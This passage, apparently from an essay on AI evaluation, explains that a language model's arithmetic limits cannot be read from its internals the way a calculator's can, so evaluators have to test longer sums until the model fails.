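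The approach is weaker beyond the tested range. The eight-digit calculator's limit can be predicted from its circuit but not from its success curve. Nobody yet knows how to find the corresponding limit from a language model's internal workings, so an evaluator who needs it will usually have to test longer sums until the model starts to fail.
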